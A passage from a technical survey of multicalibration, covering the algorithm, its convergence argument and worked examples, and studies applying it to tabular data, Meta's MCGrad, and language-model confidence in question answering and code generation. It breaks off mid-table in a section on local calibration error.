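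They justify this choice by imagining an auditor who examines the outcomes afterwards and finds a group that did better than predicted. The group may have been lucky, or the predictor may have underestimated it. If a simple computation could have identified the group in advance, the predictor should have predicted its average outcome correctly. The predictor's designers don't have to decide beforehand which groups to protect, and the groups need not involve race or sex.

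The same reasoning led them to strengthen calibration instead of requiring equal error rates. Even accurate scores can have unequal error rates, as in the COMPAS dispute. In their example, a forecaster correctly gives one city an 80% chance of rain each day and another city a 20% chance, so dry days get much higher forecasts in the first city than in the second. But nobody could have known in advance which days would be dry, so a forecaster should not have to be accurate on dry days as a group.

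### The definition

Let f(x) be the score for an input x and p(x) the true probability of the outcome. For a group S and a score v, let S_v be the members of S with that score. A predictor is α-calibrated on S if, after setting aside at most a fraction α of the group,

$$\Bigl|\,\text{average of } p(x) \text{ over } S_v \;-\; v\,\Bigr| \le \alpha \quad\text{for every score } v.$$

A predictor is α-multicalibrated on a collection of groups if it is α-calibrated on every group in the collection. With α = 0.05, for example, answers with 70% confidence must have an average success rate between 65% and 75% in every group, though the definition allows 5% of each group to be ignored.

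The tolerance applies to the average error within each S_v, however small S_v is. If it applied to the total error divided by the population size, a predictor could spread a group's members over many slightly different scores and be badly wrong at each one without exceeding the limit.

The true probabilities can't be observed, but in a large enough set the observed frequency will almost certainly be close to their average. The algorithm therefore sorts scores into intervals of width λ and skips any interval that contains less than a fraction αλ of the group. There are 1/λ intervals, so the skipped ones together contain at most a fraction α of the group. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites this repeated rounding of scores as one reason useful post-processing is hard to design.

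### The algorithm

The original algorithm starts by giving everyone a score of 0.5, though it can also start from the scores of an existing model. It goes through the groups and score levels and corrects each error as it finds it. A version that always corrects the largest error first is easier to follow:

1. For every group and score level, calculate the share w of all cases that fall there and their bias b, which is the average true rate minus the score.
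2. Choose the group and level with the largest weighted squared bias, wb².
3. Add b to all the scores there, cutting them off at 0 and 1 if necessary.
4. Repeat until every bias is within the tolerance.

With real data, the share of correct answers in a labelled sample replaces the true rate.

Each correction brings the scores closer to the true rates on average. Let A be the set of cases that the algorithm corrects. The average of p − f over A is b, so

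$$\text{mean}_A\,(p-f-b)^2 = \text{mean}_A\,(p-f)^2 - 2b\cdot b + b^2$$

$$= \text{mean}_A\,(p-f)^2 - b^2 .$$

Since A contains a share w of all cases, the mean squared distance over the whole population falls by wb². Cutting scores off at 0 and 1 can only reduce this distance further, because the true rates lie between those limits. The Brier score falls by the same amount because it equals this distance plus the variance in outcomes that no predictor can remove.

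One correction can spoil the calibration of another group and require further corrections. But the algorithm can't return to an earlier set of predictions, because each correction reduces the distance.

The same argument limits the number of corrections. Suppose every group contains at least a fraction γ of the population. Any set that the algorithm checks then contains at least a fraction αλγ, and it corrects the set only if the bias exceeds α. Each correction therefore lowers the distance by at least α² × αλγ. The distance cannot start above 1 or fall below 0, so

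$$\text{number of corrections} \le \frac{1}{\alpha^3\lambda\gamma}.$$

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove a bound of this form with a larger constant, because their algorithm works with estimated rates. If α, λ and γ are all 0.1, the simpler bound is 100,000 corrections. The actual number is usually much smaller, because the bound is for the worst case, where every correction is as small as possible and the initial scores are as bad as possible.

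The number of groups affects the running time because the algorithm may have to check every group before each correction, but it does not appear in the bound. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that finding a miscalibrated group is, in general, as hard as finding a rule that predicts noisy labels slightly better than chance. Computer scientists believe this problem has no fast general solution. Some collections of groups have a structure that makes the search faster.

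Corrections reduce squared error, so in theory multicalibration lowers accuracy little or not at all. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that any model has a multicalibrated version whose mean squared error is at most 6α higher. In practice, a correction based on a small sample may fit noise. The risk grows as the algorithm reuses the same data, because earlier results determine which sets it checks next. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this risk with a method from privacy research that reveals a new estimate only when the current score is clearly wrong.

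A program saves the corrections as a list and applies them to new inputs in the same order, as *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes.

### A worked example

Suppose a test has equal numbers of long and short questions in mathematics and in other subjects. The model gives 70% confidence to every answer, and the collection contains three groups: all questions, mathematics questions and long questions.

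| Correction | Maths, long | Maths, short | Other, long | Other, short | Mean squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rates | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | – |
| Initial scores | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.05 |
| 1. Mathematics at 0.7, −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.03 |
| 2. All at 0.7, +0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 3. Long at 0.5, −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0075 |
| 4. All at 0.5, +0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.005 |
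| 5. Long at 0.9, −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.0025 |
| 6. All at 0.9, +0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 |

The initial scores are calibrated for the test as a whole, since 70% of the answers are right. Mathematics has the largest weighted squared bias, ½ × 0.2² = 0.02, compared with ½ × 0.1² = 0.005 for long questions. Lowering the mathematics scores to 0.5 leaves the whole test miscalibrated, because the answers still scored 0.7 are right 90% of the time. The second correction fixes this. The last four corrections are equally large, so the algorithm could begin them with either the mathematics questions or the others.

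The collection has no group for short questions, but the algorithm corrects their predictions anyway. Once the predictions for long mathematics questions have moved to 0.4, only short questions are left at 0.5, so a correction to all predictions at 0.5 changes only those. The Brier score falls from 0.21 to 0.16, the lowest possible with these true rates.

Multicalibration doesn't always recover the true rates. If the true rates in the table were 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, in that order, the average would be 0.7 for the whole test, for mathematics and for long questions. The algorithm would stop at once, although every score was wrong by 20 percentage points. Detecting the errors would require another group, such as long mathematics questions.

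### Multiaccuracy

Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, developed an algorithm for the weaker condition of multiaccuracy, which compares only the averages within each group. Let y be the outcome, 1 or 0, and let c(x) be 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. Multiaccuracy requires

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\,c(x)\,(f(x)-y)\,]\,\bigr| \le \alpha$$

for every group. Multicalibration can be written in the same way if c may also depend on the score f(x), so that it can pick out, for instance, the mathematics questions with scores near 0.7.

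Kim and colleagues' algorithm trains a simple model, the auditor, to predict from the input where a classifier's scores are too high or too low, so it does not need a list of groups. If the auditor finds a pattern, the algorithm adjusts the scores accordingly and trains a new auditor. The algorithm needs only the classifier's outputs and a modest set of labelled examples, so a customer could use it on a commercial system.

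They tested it on a classifier that identifies people in photographs as men or women. They had trained the classifier on more than 200,000 pictures of celebrities, and it was 98% accurate on that collection. The auditor received no information about race, skin colour or sex. The table gives error rates on 415 faces from a set with a balanced mix of skin colours, after auditing on 855 others.

| People | Share of test | Error before | Error after |
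|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21% | 39.8% | 12.5% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23% | 5.2% | 1.0% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25% | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| All | 100% | 9.9% | 3.9% |

The increases among men amount to only about three people. But on a larger set of 6,880 faces, the error rate fell from 23.1% to 11.3% for women and rose from 0.7% to 3.2% for men. Men made up 79% of that set, so about 170 fewer women and 135 more men were misclassified. These rates imply that the overall error fell from 5.4% to 4.9%, though the paper reports 4.1% afterwards.

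Kim and colleagues say that their method does not significantly affect groups where accuracy was already high, which is hard to reconcile with the result for men. Their formal "do-no-harm" guarantee is weaker than that claim, because it allows a group's error to triple and then increase by a further amount. The experiments measured classification errors rather than calibration. They show that an auditor can find neglected groups without labels, but not that the scores became reliable probabilities.

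### Whether ordinary training is enough

If a model is miscalibrated on a recognisable group, correcting its scores for that group could lower its squared error. Developers already train models to minimise squared error or a similar loss, so training might make these corrections without a special procedure.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, proved that this holds for networks of most sizes, if training comes close enough to the lowest possible loss. They measure a network's size by its number of nodes, and consider every group that a network with k nodes could recognise from the input and the score. The argument has four steps:

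1. Suppose a network with n nodes is miscalibrated on one of these groups.
2. Attach the k-node network that recognises the group, and two more nodes to keep the corrected scores between 0 and 1. The resulting network has n + k + 2 nodes and a lower squared error.
3. The original network can therefore be close to the best of its size only if k + 2 extra nodes would reduce the lowest achievable error substantially.
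4. The lowest achievable error is between 0 and 1 and never rises with size, so such large reductions can happen at only a limited number of sizes.

For any chosen α, there are at most (k + 2)/α exceptional network sizes. At every other size, a network whose squared error is within ε of the minimum satisfies the multicalibration condition with a tolerance of √(α + ε).

This tolerance applies to a group's bias multiplied by its share of the population, so it allows more bias in smaller groups. To keep bias below 10 points in a group that contains a tenth of all cases, the tolerance must be 0.01, so α can be at most 0.0001. For groups that a 100-node network can recognise, there could then be about a million exceptional sizes, and the theorem would guarantee nothing for networks with fewer than about a million nodes. Adding a small penalty for network size to the training objective removes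 the exceptions.

The argument works only if the correction can be built into a larger model of the same kind, which isn't possible with a linear model. Logistic regression with the lowest possible loss may not even be calibrated overall.

Błasiok and colleagues assume unlimited data and computing power, and do not show that the usual training methods find networks whose loss is close enough to the minimum. They warn against concluding that fairness "comes for free". They knew of no experiment that had measured multicalibration in large networks trained on massive datasets.

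### Tests on nine datasets

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, compared ordinary training with several correction methods: the 2018 algorithm, a newer family of multicalibration algorithms, and three standard methods that ignore groups, including isotonic regression. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times. The models ranged from decision trees to neural networks with 90 million parameters. They defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each of nine datasets: five of personal or financial records, two of text and two of images.

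They judged each method mainly by its calibration error in the worst group, using a version of ECE that smooths over neighbouring scores instead of sorting them into bins. The table gives this error for four of the models, with accuracy in brackets. MEPS is a survey of medical care, Civil Comments is a collection of online comments to check for abuse, and Amazon Polarity is a set of product reviews.

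| Model and dataset | No correction | 2018 algorithm | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network, MEPS | 0.086 (86.4%) | 0.104 (83.5%) | 0.089 (86.4%) |
| Naive Bayes, MEPS | 0.287 (71.4%) | 0.104 (83.5%) | 0.122 (83.1%) |
| DistilBERT, Civil Comments | 0.060 (91.5%) | 0.043 (91.5%) | 0.032 (91.6%) |
| ResNet-56, Amazon Polarity | 0.094 (86.7%) | 0.047 (84.8%) | 0.078 (86.3%) |

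On the personal and financial records, multicalibration did little for models that were already well calibrated overall. For small neural networks, random forests and logistic regression, it did not significantly improve results on MEPS and reduced the worst group's error by at most 0.01 on three other datasets. It helped more on a set of mortgage applications, where that error fell by 0.03 to 0.07. Some of the remaining error is probably noise, especially in MEPS, which covers only about 11,000 people.

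Badly calibrated models, such as naive Bayes and support vector machines, nearly always improved by at least 0.05. Isotonic regression often helped almost as much. It has no settings to adjust and runs much faster, so Hansen and colleagues recommend trying it first.

The 2018 algorithm's results on MEPS are identical for all six types of model that the researchers tested. The researchers let the algorithm use from 5% to 100% of the training data, and chose the version with the lowest worst-group error on separate data. The chosen version probably used all the training data, leaving none to train the original models, so its scores would be the same whichever model it was correcting.

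Those scores were also not very useful. According to *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), 17% of the people in MEPS had the outcome, so always predicting "no" would be right 83% of the time. The 2018 algorithm reached 83.5%. Its scores were fairly well calibrated but hardly distinguished one person from another, like those of the forecaster who always gives the yearly average chance of rain.

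The results were better for text and images. The 2018 algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six experiments. The best result was a drop from 0.07 to 0.02, for a model that detects cancer in tissue images. Isotonic regression helped in four of the six and did better than the 2018 algorithm on Civil Comments. These datasets were larger, which makes it easier to set aside enough examples for the corrections.

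The main harm was a loss of accuracy. A network that has learned its training data well also looks calibrated on that data, so the algorithm needs examples the network wasn't trained on to find errors, which leaves fewer for training. On the mortgage data, achieving the best worst-group calibration lowered a neural network's accuracy by about two percentage points. Many settings of the algorithms brought no improvement, and searching for good ones took one to two hours for a single model with 100,000 examples. All the tasks had only two possible outcomes, and Hansen and colleagues expect that more outcomes would require much more data.

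### Use at Meta

Tax and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, developed MCGrad to avoid some of these problems. The user lists the attributes that matter, such as age and country, without defining any groups. MCGrad trains a sequence of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The trees can use the model's current score as well as the attributes, so they can identify a set such as young people in one country with scores near 0.7. Each round of training changes the scores, so MCGrad repeats the process with the new ones.

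It stops when another round would increase the loss on held-out data. It leaves the model unchanged if even the first round would increase that loss. More than one round was often necessary, and on four of the large public datasets the best number of rounds was between 20 and 35.

Tax and colleagues tested the method on 11 public datasets, correcting a logistic regression model each time. They measured each group's miscalibration relative to what chance could produce, and took the largest value. The table gives the average reduction in this measure. One column uses many automatically generated groups, and the other uses fewer than 15 groups per dataset, following Hansen and colleagues.

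| Method | Generated groups | Listed groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56% | 54% |
| A newer method without rounding | 12% | 51% |
| 2018 algorithm | 1% | 36% |
| Isotonic regression | 10% | 16% |

The second and third methods used the listed groups, so the comparison on generated groups favours MCGrad. On the listed groups, MCGrad's average lead over the newer method was small, and it was the best method on only five of the 11 datasets. It was much faster than the 2018 algorithm, taking about 20 microseconds per prediction with 1,000 groups instead of about 5,000.

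These results can be consistent with Hansen and colleagues' finding that logistic regression needs little correction, because Tax and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence for miscalibration, which increases with sample size even if the error in percentage points stays the same. Their largest datasets had more than three million people, enough to detect errors that would hardly matter for most decisions. On MEPS, where the evidence of miscalibration was weak before correction, MCGrad made almost no difference.

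Meta now uses MCGrad in hundreds of models, which together make more than a million predictions per second. In live tests on 27 models that already used Platt scaling, 24 performed significantly better with MCGrad, and Meta adopted those versions. In a separate evaluation of 120 models, overall ECE improved for 86%, with a median reduction of 54%. ECE rose by at least 8% for the worst-affected tenth of those models, and by at least 26% for the worst-affected tenth in a later evaluation of 65 models. Tax and colleagues examined some of these cases and attributed most of them to engineers' mistakes in setting up the training and test data.

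The figures come from the company that developed the method, and they describe overall performance, not calibration within groups. Ordinary recalibration also cannot account for all of the gain. Platt scaling leaves the order of the scores unchanged, but with MCGrad one model improved by 33% on a measure that depends only on that order. The added trees had evidently learned patterns that the original model missed.

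## Multicalibration applied to language model confidence

Multicalibration needs groups. Census records have columns, such as age and occupation, that can define them, but a question to a language model is only text, so researchers must first build the groups. They have clustered questions with similar meanings, asked a language model to sort them, and used simple properties such as the programming language of a piece of code. In question answering, ordinary recalibration without groups produced nearly all of the improvement. Groups helped more in code generation, and they matter most when the mix of cases changes.

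### Making groups from text

Detommaso and colleagues made the first full attempt to apply multicalibration to language model confidence in 2024, testing four models of up to 13 billion parameters on six question-answering datasets. Their main confidence score came from asking the model whether an answer was correct and comparing the probabilities of "True" and "False".

They formed one set of groups by clustering:

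1. A text encoder turns each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
2. A second program compresses each embedding to 20 numbers.
3. A statistical model divides the questions into clusters, using both the compressed embeddings and the language model's confidence score. A criterion that penalises extra clusters sets their number.

For the other method, annotation, Detommaso and colleagues propose asking a language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it concerns mathematics or requires high-school knowledge. In their experiments, they instead showed the model a list of categories and asked which ones fit the prompt. A language model also wrote the list, which had 23 categories, such as algebra, common misconceptions and hypothetical scenarios. For MMLU, a language model merged the 57 subjects into fewer topics,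 and the researchers corrected the result by hand.

### Corrections based on too few examples

The original multicalibration algorithm corrects one group at one confidence level at a time, so it can overfit when a group has few examples at that level. Detommaso and colleagues changed the algorithm in three ways to avoid this.

Their version corrects all of a group's scores above or below a chosen level, which gives it more examples for each correction. It can still find errors at particular levels. If the average error is zero among all scores up to 0.6 and among all scores up to 0.7, it must be zero among the scores in between. If this holds for every pair of levels and accuracy changes smoothly with the score, the error is zero at every score.

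These larger sets contain a range of scores, so adding the same amount to each would often be wrong. The new algorithm fits a line on the log-odds scale, which keeps the results between 0 and 1:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = a + b\,\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}}.$$

It chooses a and b to minimise the squared error in the set. It stops early if a correction does not reduce the squared error on held-out data, or if the next set to correct is too small.

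On MMLU, most of the improvement came from the larger sets, which reduced the Brier score from 0.2517 with the original algorithm to 0.2269. All the changes together reduced it to 0.2254. Linear corrections without the larger sets raised it to 0.2597, because scores at a single level are almost equal and a line through them mostly fits noise.

Besides overfitting, the original algorithm may have done badly because it stopped too early. In Detommaso and colleagues' version, it stops once every group's squared calibration error, multiplied by the group's share of the data, is at most about 1/m, where m is the number of score levels. With 20 levels, the limit is 0.05, so a group with half of the data could still have a squared error of 0.1, or a typical error of 32 percentage points. When they used the average probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence score, the algorithm classified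 answers as right or wrong with exactly the same accuracy as the untreated score on three of the six datasets, probably because it had stopped after few corrections.

### How much the groups added

The table shows results on MMLU with clusters as groups, averaged over the four models. The last column gives the share of answers that were either right and scored above 50% or wrong and scored below 50%. Linear scaling applies a single correction of the kind above to all answers, and histogram binning replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin. The multiaccuracy method is a logistic regression on the original score, with a separate shift for each group.

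| Method | Uses groups | Brier score | Answers sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | – | 0.3045 | 49.6% |
| Original algorithm | Yes | 0.2517 | 58.6% |
| Histogram binning | No | 0.2300 | 62.7% |
| Linear scaling | No | 0.2281 | 63.0% |
| New algorithm | Yes | 0.2254 | 63.4% |
| Multiaccuracy regression | Yes | 0.2239 | 63.8% |

Giving every answer a score of 50% would produce a Brier score of 0.25, which is better than the untreated confidence achieved. Linear scaling reduced the Brier score by 0.0764 and the new algorithm by 0.0791. Ordinary recalibration therefore achieved 97% of the new algorithm's improvement, and between 95% and 100% on the other five datasets. Hansen and colleagues similarly found that isotonic regression often helps badly calibrated models almost as much as multicalibration does.

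Using a better confidence score helped more than adding groups. When Detommaso and colleagues took confidence from the probabilities of the answer options, linear scaling alone reached 0.2076. On the mathematics problems in MathQA, no correction made the "True" or "False" score informative. Every method except the original algorithm scored about 0.173 and correctly classified 77.8% of the answers as right or wrong. If 22% of the answers were right, assigning 22% confidence to every answer would produce the same two figures.

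Detommaso and colleagues also measured calibration in each of 16 MMLU topics, this time with annotated topics as groups. The table gives the squared calibration error.

| Topic | Untreated | Linear scaling | Multiaccuracy regression | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.1263 | 0.0096 | 0.0096 | 0.0085 |
| Social science | 0.0707 | 0.0204 | 0.0203 | 0.0127 |
| Computer science | 0.0824 | 0.0366 | 0.0364 | 0.0254 |
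| Security | 0.1492 | 0.0377 | 0.0377 | 0.0237 |
| Religion | 0.0888 | 0.0678 | 0.0674 | 0.0643 |
| Miscellaneous | 0.0257 | 0.0322 | 0.0321 | 0.0300 |
| Average of 16 topics | 0.0906 | 0.0272 | 0.0272 | 0.0232 |

In law, the square roots of these errors were 36 points without either method, 9.8 with linear scaling and 9.2 with the new algorithm. The new algorithm had a lower error than linear scaling in all 16 topics, with the largest proportional reductions in social science, security and computer science. Both methods increased the error on miscellaneous questions, contrary to the statement in the paper's caption that every topic improved.

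The regression results suggest that the group labels do not explain the new algorithm's advantage over ordinary recalibration, although Detommaso and colleagues credit them for it. Giving each annotated topic its own shift changed the error by at most 0.0004 in any topic, so the labels seem to have added almost no information. Even without topics, the new algorithm can correct high and low scores differently, which linear scaling cannot do as freely.

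Small samples inflate squared calibration error just as they inflate ECE. With B bins, n questions and accuracy p, a perfectly calibrated model has an expected measured squared error of about Bp(1 − p)/n. The test set was a fifth of the data, so a topic made from one MMLU subject with 171 questions would have about 34 test questions. With ten bins and 50% accuracy, chance alone would produce an error of about 0.07, which is more than the 0.064 that remained for the religion topic.

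Clusters did better than annotated topics in one case. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with token probabilities as the confidence score, histogram binning lowered the Brier score from 0.2294 to 0.1876, and the regression with cluster groups lowered it to 0.1795. The groups accounted for about a sixth of the total improvement. Groups also helped with Liu and Wu's biographies, where errors were concentrated among obscure people.

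### Code generation

Code has properties that a program can measure. Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges (2025), in *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation*, formed groups by programming language, by length, and by complexity or the benchmark's difficulty label. They tested Qwen3-Coder, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on three sets of programming problems: LiveCodeBench (1,055 problems in Python), MultiPL-E (2,952 in 18 languages) and McEval (1,707 in 40 languages).

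Each model wrote ten solutions to every problem. A solution counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests, and its initial confidence was the average probability of the tokens in the output, including the written reasoning. All translations of a problem were put in either the training data or the test data, so a method could not score well because its training data included a test problem in another language.

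The results use the Brier skill score,

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier score}}{\text{Brier score of always giving the base rate}},$$

which is 0 for a forecaster who gives every solution the same average chance and 1 for a perfect one.

| Problems | Model | Untreated | Platt scaling | One shift per group | Multicalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen3 | −0.54 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
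| LiveCodeBench | GPT-OSS | −0.08 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| MultiPL-E | Qwen3 | −0.35 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| MultiPL-E | GPT-OSS | −2.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| MultiPL-E | DeepSeek | −1.63 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| McEval | Qwen3 | −0.24 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| McEval | GPT-OSS | −0.23 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| McEval | DeepSeek | −0.67 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Average | | −0.73 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

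The "multicalibrated" column uses the algorithm of Detommaso and colleagues. It improved on Platt scaling in every row, by 0.20 on average, though the paper's abstract gives 0.37. Adding one shift per group, a simpler method that aims only at multiaccuracy, did just as well on this measure. The original multicalibration algorithm did worse than Platt scaling in seven of the eight rows.

The largest gain, for GPT-OSS on LiveCodeBench, may be partly trivial. Campos and colleagues found that GPT-OSS failed mainly by producing no usable code. When it did produce code, 91% of it was correct. Grouping responses by code length could therefore separate out many failures because they contained no code, which a user could also see.

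When cases with missing code are excluded, Qwen3's skill score was 0.28 with histogram binning and 0.42 with multicalibration, so missing code doesn't explain the gain. Histogram binning had the lower ECE (0.050, compared with 0.069), so the gain in skill must have come from better separation of correct and incorrect solutions. A solution's length or difficulty provides evidence about whether it works beyond the model's own confidence.

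Results by group show where a common correction fails. The table gives Qwen3's squared calibration error on McEval.

| Group | Untreated | Platt scaling | Multicalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | 0.556 | 0.250 | 0.036 |
| C | 0.130 | 0.039 | 0.019 |
| Python | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.027 |
| Lua | 0.119 | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| High complexity | 0.261 | 0.047 | 0.007 |
| Low complexity | 0.052 | 0.005 | 0.003 |

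In Rust, the typical error fell from 75 points to 50 with Platt scaling and to 19 with multicalibration. Platt scaling was already enough for Lua. McEval averages only about 43 problems per language, and only some were in the test data, so the exact figures for individual languages are uncertain. Campos and colleagues also removed types of group one at a time. Of the types used alone, programming language helped most and complexity least, but using all three gave the best results.

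### Sets of similar questions

Overlapping groups are not necessary if each user cares about one kind of question. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024) requires calibration within non-overlapping sets of similar questions and answers. The researchers embed each question-answer pair and repeatedly split the collection in two along one of the embedding's dimensions. The number of splits determines the number of sets, and with no splits the requirement is ordinary calibration.

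Recalibrating each set separately would overfit the small ones. The main method in *QA-Calibration* therefore fits a logistic curve for each set but pulls the curves toward a common one, most strongly where a set has few examples. It then groups the answers in each set into bins by score and gives every answer in a bin the curve's average value for that bin.

Manggala and colleagues tested two models, Mistral and Google's Gemma, on five question-answering datasets. The models expressed confidence either as a number or in a phrase, and Llama 3.1 judged whether their answers matched the correct ones. The table gives the average absolute calibration error within sets on MMLU.

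| Confidence | Model | Untreated | Platt scaling | Common curve, bins in each set | Curve and bins for each set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase | Mistral | 0.532 | 0.249 | 0.163 | 0.160 |
| Phrase | Gemma | 0.603 | 0.201 | 0.181 | 0.182 |
| Number | Mistral | 0.639 | 0.258 | 0.160 | 0.149 |
| Number | Gemma | 0.636 | 0.228 | 0.161 | 0.151 |

The full method reduced the error by 0.07 on average compared with Platt scaling, but little of this seems to come from information about the sets. In the version with a common curve, the same confidence gets nearly the same corrected score in every set, because the bins only average the values of that curve. This version is close to Platt scaling with rounded scores, yet it did almost as well as the full method, and separate curves improved the result by 0.01 at most. Rounding may have reduced the measured error by leaving fewer score levels, each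 with more answers and less noise.

Other baselines add to the doubt. Methods that binned the scores for all questions together had errors of 0.35 to 0.39, much higher than Platt scaling's, even though they used the same scores and labels.

Manggala and colleagues also measured how accurate the answers were above a range of confidence thresholds. The full method averaged 0.26 to 0.31, compared with 0.25 to 0.27 for the untreated scores and 0.12 to 0.19 for Platt scaling. Platt scaling's figures are probably low because it moved most scores below the higher thresholds. They do not mean that it ranked the answers worse, since it keeps them in the same order as long as its fitted curve rises.

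### Estimating shares in a new population

Multicalibration has a stronger advantage when social scientists use a language model's scores to estimate a proportion, such as the share of a country's political texts that mention immigration. Averaging calibrated scores gives the right share in the population that supplied the labelled examples, but not necessarily in other populations.

Suppose the labelled sample is half speeches and half social media posts, and the model gives every text a 60% chance of mentioning immigration. In fact, 80% of the speeches and 40% of the posts mention it, so the scores are calibrated overall. In another country, 90% of the texts are posts.

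| | Labelled sample | New country |
|---|---|---|
| Share of posts | 50% | 90% |
| True share mentioning immigration | 60% | 44% |
| Estimate, calibrated overall | 60% | 60% |
| Estimate, calibrated for speeches and posts | 60% | 44% |

*Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs* (Linder, Leeper and colleagues, 2026) proves that multicalibration is sufficient for an unbiased estimate under covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the chance of the outcome for each kind of input does not. Correcting for a classifier's known error rates doesn't remove the bias, because those rates also depend on the mix. In the paper's simulation, the bias of standard methods grew with the size of the shift, while the multicalibrated estimate stayed close to the true value.

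Linder and colleagues then estimated employment in American states from census data and used a language model to classify political texts from four countries. They report that multicalibration substantially reduced bias in both cases. The idea builds on *Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022), which connected multicalibration to drawing valid conclusions about many populations from one source of data.

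Every method of extending an estimate to a new population must assume that something stays the same. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) illustrates this with simulated data in which 20% of the items belonged to the category of interest. Averaging the raw scores gave an estimate of 39.7%, and calibration with up to 2,000 labelled items brought it to 20.4%. To extend the estimate, a researcher can assume either that the calibration curve stays the same or that the scores of items inside and outside the category keep the same distributions, and each assumption requires a different formula. With multicalibration, the curve only has to stay the same within each group. In the example, the estimate would still be wrong if posts in the new country mentioned immigration more often than those in the sample.

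### Choosing groups and recognising them later

The choice of groups determines which errors the method can find. Clustering requires no list of topics, but a cluster may have no clear meaning to a user. Annotated categories are easier to understand, though the MMLU results show that a sensible list of topics may add little. A group is useful when its answers are right more or less often than answers given with the same confidence elsewhere, as with Rust.

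Researchers can also choose groups based on a known fault in a model. Developers often use language models as judges to choose the better of two answers. These judges can favour an answer for irrelevant reasons, such as its length. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats such a bias as miscalibration within a group of comparisons and corrects it after the judge gives its score. The paper reports less bias and better judgments on five benchmark datasets.

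The system must also be able to identify which groups a new prompt or answer belongs to. A program can quickly measure the length of a solution or recognise its language, but the difficulty labels in a programming benchmark don't exist for a developer's own request. Annotating each prompt with another call to a language model adds cost and delay, and the labels can be wrong. If the same model annotates the calibration data and the later prompts, the guarantee applies to the questions that model labels as law, which may differ from those a lawyer would label as law.

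Sometimes the most useful group is the individual user. *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?* examined more than 24 million interactions between programmers and a coding assistant. Applying the same Platt scaling to all users did not consistently make confidence more useful, but a separate calibrator for each user could help if that user had enough data. These calibrators learn to predict whether the programmer will accept the suggested code, which isn't the same as whether the code is correct.

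Confidence is harder to calibrate on unfamiliar prompts. Detommaso and colleagues warn that their guarantee holds only for prompts drawn from the same distribution as the calibration data, and not for prompts designed to mislead the model. A change in the mix of known groups does little harm, but a new kind of question may fall into an existing cluster and receive a correction learned from different questions. Manggala and colleagues use a general calibrator for pairs whose embeddings lie outside the range of their sets, but hardly any test pairs fell outside it because the test data came from the same datasets as the calibration data. The code experiments also tested each method on new problems from the same benchmark as its calibration data, so they don't show how large the errors would be on other kinds of programming work.

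## Finding miscalibrated regions without predefined groups

A model's errors may be concentrated in a group that nobody has labelled. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of programs that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Some rely on seeing a chest drain, a device used in treatment, so they often miss collapsed lungs in patients without one. Patient records may not include whether a drain is visible, so evaluators may have no way to define these patients as a group in advance.

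Several methods search for miscalibrated regions using the model's errors instead of a list of groups. In a 2026 test on language models, 18 of 48 combinations of model and benchmark had a region where calibration was clearly worse than it was overall. It is hard to describe what the regions have in common, and any search over many possible regions will find some that appear miscalibrated by chance.

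### Averaging errors over similar inputs

One outcome can't show whether the confidence in a single answer was right, so these methods pool similar inputs. Luo, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2021), in *Local Calibration*, measured similarity with a neural network that turns each input into a list of features. Their local calibration error (LCE) at an input x is an average over the inputs in the same confidence bin, with the nearest ones counting most. If c_i is the confidence in answer i, o_i is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and k is a weight that shrinks with distance, then

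$$\text{LCE}(x) = \left|\frac{\sum_i k(x,x_i)\,(c_i-o_i)}{\sum_i k(x,x_i)}\right|.$$

A setting called the bandwidth controls how fast the weight shrinks. With a very large bandwidth, every input in the bin counts equally, so the LCE equals the bin's calibration error. The LCE measures only whether a single answer was right if the bandwidth is so small that no other input counts. Luo and colleagues chose values in between.

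Suppose a model gives 70% confidence to every answer, and the answers fall into two equally large regions.

| Region | True success rate | LCE | Squared distance from 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.10 | 0.01 |
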